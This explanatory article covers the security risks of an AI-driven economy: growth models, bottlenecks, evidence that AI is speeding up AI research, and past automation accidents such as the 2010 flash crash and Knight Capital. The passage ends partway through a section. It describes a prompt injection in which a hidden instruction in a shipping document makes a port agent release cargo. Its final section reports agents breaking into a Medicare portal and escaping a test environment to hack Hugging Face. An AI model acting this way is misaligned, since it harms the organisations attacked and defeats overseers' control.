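# Security risks of an AI-driven economic transition in cyberspace, on Earth and in space

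## The AI-driven economic transition and the three domains

An AI-driven economic transition is a change in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the work of producing goods and services and make many of the decisions that direct it. No country has gone through one, but parts of it are already visible in companies that use AI systems to write software, answer customers, control robots and assist research. The transition is a matter of security as well as economics because an economy that grows and reacts faster may change too quickly for the institutions that protect it, such as regulators, courts and armed forces, to keep up. The risks arise in three domains: computer networks, the Earth's surface, and space.

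### Where the three domains come from

The three-part division comes from Jayshree Pandya, chief executive of Risk Group, a company that hosts discussions of security risks. Pandya wrote of "cyberspace, geospace and space" in a February 2019 Forbes article on the technological singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. A 2020 repost is still available as Cognitive World's *The Troubling Trajectory Of Technological Singularity*.

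Pandya argues that machine intelligence will keep growing exponentially until it passes the human brain. People and their devices produce ever more data, which learning algorithms use to improve. New "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the brain's circuitry, will let those algorithms run in many more places. In Pandya's view, nothing in evolution gives a machine that intelligent a reason to be friendly to people, so its arrival would change the basis of security, and governments would need a single response across all three domains.

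Pandya spends one short paragraph on the economy, observing that automation has often driven economic progress and asking, without answering, what growth would look like if AI could replace people in every process. The article contains no growth model and no security incident, and its only figures are the size of the world's population and a rough count of the data people have stored. Its premise about chips is also outdated, since developers train today's leading systems on graphics processors and similar chips built for mass calculation, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Pandya's question about growth remains useful, as does the idea that one technology could unsettle all three domains together.

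Pandya does not define the domains there. Cyberspace is the easiest to define. It consists of computer networks, the software on them and the data they carry. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* reproduces the US military's definition, which also includes embedded processors and controllers. Under that definition, the small computer that opens a valve in a power station is part of cyberspace.

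Geospace is a more awkward term because in physics, and in NASA's usage, it means the region of space around the Earth, full of charged particles and magnetic fields. In Pandya's scheme it has to mean the Earth's surface, with its territory and physical infrastructure. In an August 2019 article on cyber warfare, Pandya lists "aquaspace" (the seas) as a fourth domain, but neither that list nor the three-domain one includes the air. The simplest fix is to define geospace as land, seas, airspace and everything people have built there. Space then means Earth orbit and beyond, including the satellites there and the ground stations that run them, since satellites are of little use without those stations.

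Armed forces divide the world differently. NATO, the North American and European military alliance, uses five domains, which NATO Allied Command Transformation lists as maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. NATO recognised cyberspace as an operational domain in 2016 and space in 2019, according to Finabel (2024), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies. MCDC, a multinational military research programme, notes that nations differ over which domains they recognise. *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre on air power, points out that US doctrine lists the domains without defining the term.

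The military list suits commanders, who need to know which service operates where. For someone studying an economy, it makes sense to merge land, sea and air, since a single shipment of goods may use all of them. But the merger hides differences in security, since a seabed cable is much harder to guard than a fenced substation. Cyberspace also overlaps with the other two domains, because its servers sit in buildings and their data travel through cables or via satellites.

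### Agents, compute and data centres

Most current AI systems are built on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. A chatbot built on such a model answers questions, while an AI agent also takes actions by itself to complete a task. The agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to interact with the outside world. For example, an agent with access to a trading account can buy a share as well as recommend it.

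Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated use from downloads, which don't measure what agents did with the tools. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Despite these limits, the shift towards action tools is fairly clear. Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, where a mistake can be expensive and hard to reverse.

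Agents need compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Each use of the trained model requires further compute, and models that work through a problem in steps before answering require more still.

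Most of this equipment is housed in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, with the electricity supply, cooling and network connections to keep them running. If an economy left its daily work to agents, that work would stop when the data centres stopped, much as a factory stops when the power grid fails. Although agents act in cyberspace, they run on computers on the Earth's surface, which someone can switch off or bomb.

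### Two meanings of machine speed

The phrase "machine speed" has a military background. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Work expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". In this sense, a system works at machine speed when it acts before a person could understand and stop the action. The threshold varies with the task. It may be a few seconds for an incoming missile, but longer than a night when a person has to check company software that an AI agent rewrote overnight.

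Discussions of an AI-driven economy tend to run this together with something else, the speed at which output grows. The two can come apart.

Coal brought fast growth without fast decisions. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, describes how the spread of fossil fuels in the nineteenth century set off an unprecedented expansion of industry and population. Owners, engineers and ministers still made decisions at a human pace, and could usually change their minds before a railway or mill was built. Trading software, by contrast, buys and sells shares in a fraction of a second, too quickly for any trader to follow, and has at times helped to crash prices. But this rapid trading adds almost nothing to what the companies produce.

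The distinction matters because fast growth and fast decisions strain different institutions. Fast growth causes problems over months and years, as inspectors fall behind the number of plants they must inspect and rival governments watch the balance of power shift. Fast decisions leave an operator only seconds or minutes to respond. More inspectors would not help with that, so the operator needs a limit or a forced pause built into the system beforehand. AI could bring both kinds of speed, since the agents that raise output would also make decisions, but each needs its own evidence.

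### Attack, accident and structural risk

Analysts have long sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody sets out to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In an economic transition, deliberate attack includes using AI as a weapon and attacking the AI systems an economy depends on. AI agents are exposed to both kinds of attack. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models working as chatbots. Accidents also become more serious with agents, because a mistake can be an action already taken rather than an answer that might mislead someone.

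Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents misses some of them. They cite the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war by changing what cautious governments felt they had to do, even though nobody misused them and they worked as designed.

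Structural risk is harm that comes from changed incentives and dependence, with no single culprit. Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, defines it as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI enters a wider system of people, organisations and machines. These dynamics include chains of action and reaction, incentives, and inequalities of power. Kilian divides the causes by where they start. Some start in society, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others start with the technology, as when AI makes a dangerous skill easier to acquire and so changes who can threaten whom. Society and technology can also reinforce each other. Companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, governments invest for fear of falling behind other governments, and the public money speeds up the companies. Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as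 the forces that drive all of these causes, acting on individuals and firms as well as on states.

The scheme has an obvious weakness, because most disasters mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives in proportions that nobody can measure. Kilian concedes that sorting the causes is a chicken-and-egg problem, and reports that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural. If almost all risks are structural, the category does little to distinguish them. Kilian builds on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke, 2022), a post written with Jess Whittlestone that had tried to clarify the concept.

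Zwetsloot and Dafoe avoid much of this problem with a test: would the danger have largely gone away if one person had behaved differently? If so, it makes sense to look at that person, whether a criminal or a careless engineer. If somebody else in the same position would probably have done the same, the cause is structural. They compare structural causes to those of an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

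Under this test, one event can also belong under two headings. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, the death was an accident with a structural cause. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors', and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

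Stein judged in March 2026 that the structural risks of agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised, referring to the damage that large numbers of agents might do by acting at once, for example by all withdrawing their users' deposits from a bank. Kilian also counts the pressures that make later damage more likely, and so treats the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, as a structural risk already under way. Those pressures are easy to document, but the evidence that they lead to actual harm is mainly historical analogy, and Kilian calls direct links between technological progress and conflict "tenuous".

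Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. Their two sections on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy. Neither obviously covers the pressure a government feels to go to war, so the structural risks that matter most for security get less attention there than attacks and accidents.

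### An automated port

A container port could depend on all three domains at once. AI agents running in a data centre some distance away would schedule the ships, direct the cranes and release cargo to lorries, while the vehicles in the yard would find their positions by satellite.

A smuggling gang hides an instruction in a shipping document. The port's AI agent treats it as a legitimate order and releases a container without inspection. The port can respond to this deliberate attack by closing the loophole and helping the police find the gang.

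In another week, a software update changes the unit in which one shipping line reports weights. The agent misreads the figures, and the cranes load heavy containers above light ones until a stack collapses. The collapse is an accident with no gang involved, and better testing would probably have caught the error.

Now suppose the software works perfectly. Shipping lines prefer the fastest ports, so every port in the region buys the same system and lets go the staff who knew how to run a yard by hand. Each manager's choice is sensible, because a port that refused would lose business to a competitor. Replacing any one manager would therefore change very little. After ten years, one supplier's failure could stop the region's trade, and a hostile government would have good reason to study that supplier closely. A national regulator could require every port under its authority to keep a trained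 crew and practise working without the system, but ports across the border would still compete on speed, and there is no authority over both countries to impose the same rule.

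## How fast output could grow and what would slow it

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a decimal (0.03 for 3%). At 3% a year, roughly the fastest that economies have grown over long periods, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years. If a government took ten years to plan and build a power station, the economy would by then be about a third larger at 3% growth, and almost fourteen times its original size at 30%.

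Economists who take the faster figure seriously call it explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as annual gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, exceeding its previous record by 30%. They use the record rather than the previous year so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

### The argument for explosive growth

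A shortage of people limits ordinary economic growth. A rich country can turn its income into more machines and research, but it cannot turn income directly into more adult workers, and extra machines add less and less when nobody is free to run them. In semi-endogenous growth models, growth depends on researchers finding new ideas, and each idea is harder to find than the last. Long-run growth in these models settles near the growth rate of the population.

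The argument for explosive growth is that AI could end this shortage. It has three premises:

1. AI substitutes for labour. It does a worker's whole job instead of helping with it. A tool that helps an accountant still needs an accountant, so the number of accountants still limits the work.
2. People can copy AI labour by adding compute. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, whereas a company with one working AI agent can start another as soon as it has the chips and electricity.
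3. The output pays for more compute and more research. Part of what AI workers produce buys chips to run more of them, and part pays for research that makes them all more productive.

Erdil and Besiroglu model output as Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the computers doing the work. The exponent β determines how much output rises with capital. If β is 1, building a second copy of every factory and data centre doubles output. Research spending raises A, but with diminishing returns. Economists summarise those returns as the ratio λ/φ, where λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up discovery and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

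If λ/φ + β is greater than 1, doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, and the growth rate keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy, from work by Bloom and colleagues, so β only has to exceed 0.68. The condition is easy to meet if the first premise holds, so nearly all the doubt is about that premise.

They also show that explosive growth would not require new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. In this case, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of income that a society saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a best guess at how much computing a human brain does. A saving rate of 20% is then enough, which is in line with what Western countries have historically saved. But if an AI worker cost $60,000, the same formula would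 require a society to save about 53% of its income. The $15,000 estimate also covers only computing and electricity, and assumes software as efficient as the brain. It may be reasonable for a programmer, but it leaves out the cost of the robot body that an AI bricklayer would need.

Forecasts based on such models vary widely. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing was improving at the time, about 40%. In 2021, Tom Davidson estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They warn against high confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

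### How unfinished automation limits the gain

The main objection is that the tasks AI cannot do will limit how fast output can grow. Suppose a firm needs 100 days to develop a product, and AI does 90 days' worth of that work a hundred times faster. The 90 days shrink to less than one, but the other ten remain, so the product still takes almost 11 days, which is about nine times faster than before.

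If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/k). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

| Share of work automated | Overall gain at 100 times the speed | Upper limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
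| 100% | 100 times | none |

When AI does 90% of a firm's work, the remaining human work takes up about 92% of the firm's time. Making the AI faster would therefore barely help, and raising its share of the work to 99% would help far more.

The formula treats the list of tasks as fixed, but real firms can rearrange their work. A manufacturer might replace some physical testing with thousands of cheap simulations. The economists' models differ in how much of this rearranging they assume is possible.

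In a 2018 model summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. As automation makes some goods cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever still takes human time, such as nursing, and these slow-growing activities come to dominate the economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If it is strong, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a modest rate. If AI also automates research, the model can produce accelerating growth or even a singularity, in which output heads towards infinity in a finite time. The result depends most on how essential the remaining human tasks are assumed to be.

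Erdil and Besiroglu's results depend on AI being able to replace workers across most or all tasks, which leaves few human bottlenecks. They complain that many critics name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would still allow. That is a reasonable complaint, but the bottlenecks remain, and they themselves list land, energy and the time it takes to build up capital among the reasons for doubt.

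*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research group Epoch AI, is meant to track the transition year by year. It combines estimates of how compute improves AI and how better AI automates tasks with a growth model in which people decide how much to invest. The key assumption is how much compute it takes to automate each further share of the work. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make building very quickly more expensive than building steadily, so investment cannot jump overnight. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, which makes *GATE* more useful for finding out what a forecast depends on than for settling which forecast is right.

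The bottleneck formula also limits the size of the gain, but not how quickly it arrives. If a whole economy became nine times more productive over 30 years, it would grow by less than 8% a year. If the same gain took eight years, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year before slowing. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst as one of their three routes to explosive growth. Eight years of such growth could be as disruptive for regulators and armed forces as permanently faster growth.

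### Employment so far

*Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, a 2026 newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes early employment figures in the occupations most exposed to AI as remarkably stable. Employment should be falling first in those occupations if AI were already doing workers' whole jobs on a large scale. But layoffs at technology companies had passed 115,000 for the year by the end of May. CSIS expects AI to spread unevenly and sees the most uncertainty for paralegals, junior analysts, insurance adjusters and others who process information and make routine judgements.

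Stable employment suggests that the first premise, that AI does a worker's whole job, did not yet hold across much of the economy. Output could still have grown, because a firm can keep its staff and produce more.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside AI companies, where AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team reviewed performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to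 help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and a figure of only 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the 80% figure. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not trying to confirm an existing belief.

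Progress can also speed up when researchers find a better method. METR's published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on the public index since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

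Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on how much compute is used to train it and on methods that use the compute more efficiently. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not speed up, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for methods, which implies four to nine times for labour. Cotra settles on about tenfold for labour because good ideas also run out sooner when people look faster. That is close to the twelvefold gain that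 Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for experiments would also have grown, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers. In Tadepalli's model, progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labour alone yields about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both yields ten times the progress. Once Tadepalli allows for extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's team was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point concerns the compute researchers use for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the supply of chips limits automated research more tightly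 than METR's figure suggests.

Measures of activity can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the rise in productivity. A discussion of the figures between METR researcher Kwa and readers shows why. If coding took half of an engineer's time and the other work could not be sped up, even instant coding could at most double the output of useful code. An eightfold rise suggests that AI sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code is worth little. For instance, the engineers may be testing many more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

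Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. Results varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Under the bottleneck formula, this unevenness slows overall progress because someone still has to write that code. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

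### How fast organisations can change

Faster AI research would bring better models sooner, but the rest of the economy may not be able to use them at the same pace. Economists have become more willing to believe that it could. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an 88-word statement called "We Must Act Now". They said AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with large job losses or major gains in living standards, as quoted in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed it, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

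The statement shows how far concern has spread, but it does not forecast 30% growth or any other rate, and it describes only what AI "may" do over the next ten years. In the accompanying announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), organiser Anton Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI might give them only a few years. Another organiser, Tom Cunningham of METR, compared the situation to driving in fog. Neither remark explains what would make adoption faster this time.

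In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

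They also doubt that current measurements capture the hardest research. Most tests of automated AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result may soon be outdated, and Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. But it is consistent with METR's evidence, much of which also comes from tasks with clear answers.

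Kapoor and colleagues plausibly explain why employment in the exposed occupations stayed stable while AI research sped up, but their explanation is less reliable as a forecast. New companies built around AI agents from the start would have no old routines to change, and might take business from firms that adapt slowly. These companies would avoid the delays caused by habit and poor organisation, but not those caused by clinical trials or electricity shortages.

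### Which security risks need explosive growth

A sudden shift in national power would probably require close to explosive growth, because one country's lead over another builds up slowly when both grow by a few per cent a year. A general failure of inspectors and courts to keep up with new factories and firms would probably require it too. But a government might act out of fear before such growth happens, if a forecast shows its rival about to pull ahead, even if the forecast is wrong.

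Most of the other risks depend only on AI being widely adopted. The automated port with a single supplier would be just as vulnerable in an economy growing by 2% a year, and so would high-speed trading systems and data centres that become worth attacking because so many businesses depend on them.

An AI system that finds software flaws is useful to an attacker even if it adds nothing to national output. Attackers also face few of the obstacles that slow lawful adoption. A criminal gang can use a new system the day it gets access, without the approval process that may take a hospital years.

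## Decisions made faster than people can check them

A company loses control of an AI agent when it gives the agent a job in which mistakes do damage faster than staff can catch them, even if the economy is not growing by 30% a year.

An inequality states this risk exactly. Let H be the time a faulty system takes to do serious harm. People need time to notice that something is wrong (N), to understand it well enough to know what to stop (U), and to intervene (I). They cannot prevent the harm by hand when

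H < N + U + I.

Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as serious. For a company it might be a loss too large to absorb.

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI agent order its stock. At 2 a.m. a change in a data file makes every shelf look empty, and the agent starts placing binding orders worth $50,000 a minute. The chain can absorb a loss of $1 million, so H, the time it has to stop the agent before losses exceed that amount, is 20 minutes.

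| Time | Step | Minutes taken | Orders placed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The fault begins | – | $0 |
| 2:15 | An alarm reaches the night manager | 15 | $750,000 |
| 2:40 | An engineer works out which system is at fault | 25 | $2 million |
| 2:50 | The engineer cuts off the agent's access | 10 | $2.5 million |

People need 50 minutes to stop the agent but have only 20. Even with an instant alarm, the agent would keep ordering for 35 minutes, at a loss of $1.75 million. Letting the manager shut it down without waiting for a diagnosis would save 25 minutes, but the loss would still reach $1.25 million. A spending cap of $10,000 a minute would work much better. It would raise the available time, H, to 100 minutes, and the same 50-minute response would cost $500,000.

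### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems keep producing such situations. He looked for two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see, so small failures that are harmless alone can combine. Tight coupling means the system has too little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading.

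The danger comes from combining tight coupling with interactive complexity. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. Anyone can see where a bottle has jammed on a bottling line, even though the line is tightly coupled. Tight coupling shortens H in the inequality, and interactive complexity lengthens U.

Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents "no matter how effective conventional safety devices are". He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may still be rare.

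In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, a US research organisation, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. Companies and governments are adding AI agents to systems that were already complex, including some that Perrow wrote about. The agents act quickly and unpredictably, and the systems are more interconnected than they were 25 years ago. Jackson therefore tells planners to assume a future of "inevitable normal AI accidents", and expects these to happen often enough to reduce the economic benefits of AI. Most would cost far less than a national catastrophe, though some could cost billions of dollars.

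Perrow's theory supports the claim that accidents are "inevitable" better than the claim that they are "frequent". For frequency, Jackson relies on recent news, such as reports of agents wiping companies' code or leaking sensitive information, and on a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte. Almost a quarter of the companies surveyed, all of which already used AI, were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. This is reasonable evidence that small accidents will be common, but much weaker evidence about large ones. Jackson also accepts that failures that do little damage could be a healthy part of learning to use a new technology.

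The theory is also hard to refute, because if a system runs safely for ten years, a believer can still say that its accident is yet to come. The theory is more useful for explaining how accidents happen. Finance offers a good test of those explanations, because trading firms handed decisions to software long before AI agents existed and regulators investigated the results in detail.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

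US investors had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, describes how one institution then used a trading program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. The contracts, called E-Minis, follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

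The program set its selling rate by how much everyone had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the futures contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Their reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Arbitragers, who profit from price gaps between markets, then sold shares in response to the falling futures prices, which spread the decline to the stock market. Chilton found "no one culprit". Most of the programs involved were doing what their owners had designed them to do.

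The steepest part of the fall took far less time than a person needs to react. Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate for CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, put the key moment at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. The contract fell 12.75 points, just over 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points.

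The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. This circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, gave buyers time to return, and the futures price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Investors' losses are hard to total because prices recovered quickly, so traders who bought at the low prices gained what the sellers lost.

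Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published their main findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. They needed almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading. The circuit breaker worked without any explanation because it reacted to a price, which removed U from the sum.

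### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, an accident involving its own software nearly destroyed the firm. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident back to 2003.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The feature split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it could stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

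When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth started the old feature, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

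Knight had a chance to notice the problem almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed those emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from, and the monitoring screen fell behind as trading grew.

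To fix the problem, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and began to send unwanted orders too.

The loss pushed Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

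The accident looks like a textbook case for Perrow, because several small decisions, made years apart, combined in a system too fast to correct by hand. Yet the SEC found that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented it. Both readings can be right. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data for live trading, and it responded by fixing that particular problem. A firm can prevent any accident it thinks of, but it is unlikely to think of them all, so the better lesson from Knight is to limit the damage an unforeseen fault can do.

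### What a circuit breaker needs

Knight had limits, but they did not stop the faulty orders. It had set a $2 million ceiling on the account where the shares piled up, but had not connected the ceiling to the system that sent orders. Another control rejected prices more than 9.5% away from the market's best offers. It did not cover orders received before the opening, including the 212 that started the trouble, and it would not have caught a fault that caused enormous quantities of shares to be traded at nearly normal prices.

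Even a well-designed circuit breaker covers only the market whose operator controls it. US shares trade on many venues, and in 2010 a pause on one did not apply to the others. After the flash crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits and similar pauses across what it called the "highly fragmented" stock markets. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its case, and regulators later introduced common limits for individual shares.

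Most of an AI-driven economy would have no exchange, because agents that order inventory, rewrite software and schedule hospital appointments do not send their decisions through any single company's computers. A cloud provider can cut off the agents on its own servers, and a payment network can freeze transfers, but each sees only part of the activity. There is also no obvious equivalent of a share price, which everyone can watch and which moves sharply when something goes wrong.

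Stopping can also be dangerous. Traders lose little if the market closes for five seconds, but a hospital or a power grid has to keep working. Their operators need a safe fallback, such as staff who can still do the job by hand, and the automated ports had let those staff go.

### Agent accidents in 2026

In the AI agent incidents of 2026, the agents acted quickly, but the people responsible took weeks or months to find out.

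Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. No outside attacker was involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

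- 19 June: within about an hour, the agent retrieves both public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 11 September: the agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
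- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a security flaw.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything, so the known harm was small. But the delay was far longer than the hour or so the agent needed, and a more damaging breach might have gone unnoticed just as long. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

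In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published reports on six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework. OpenAI disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

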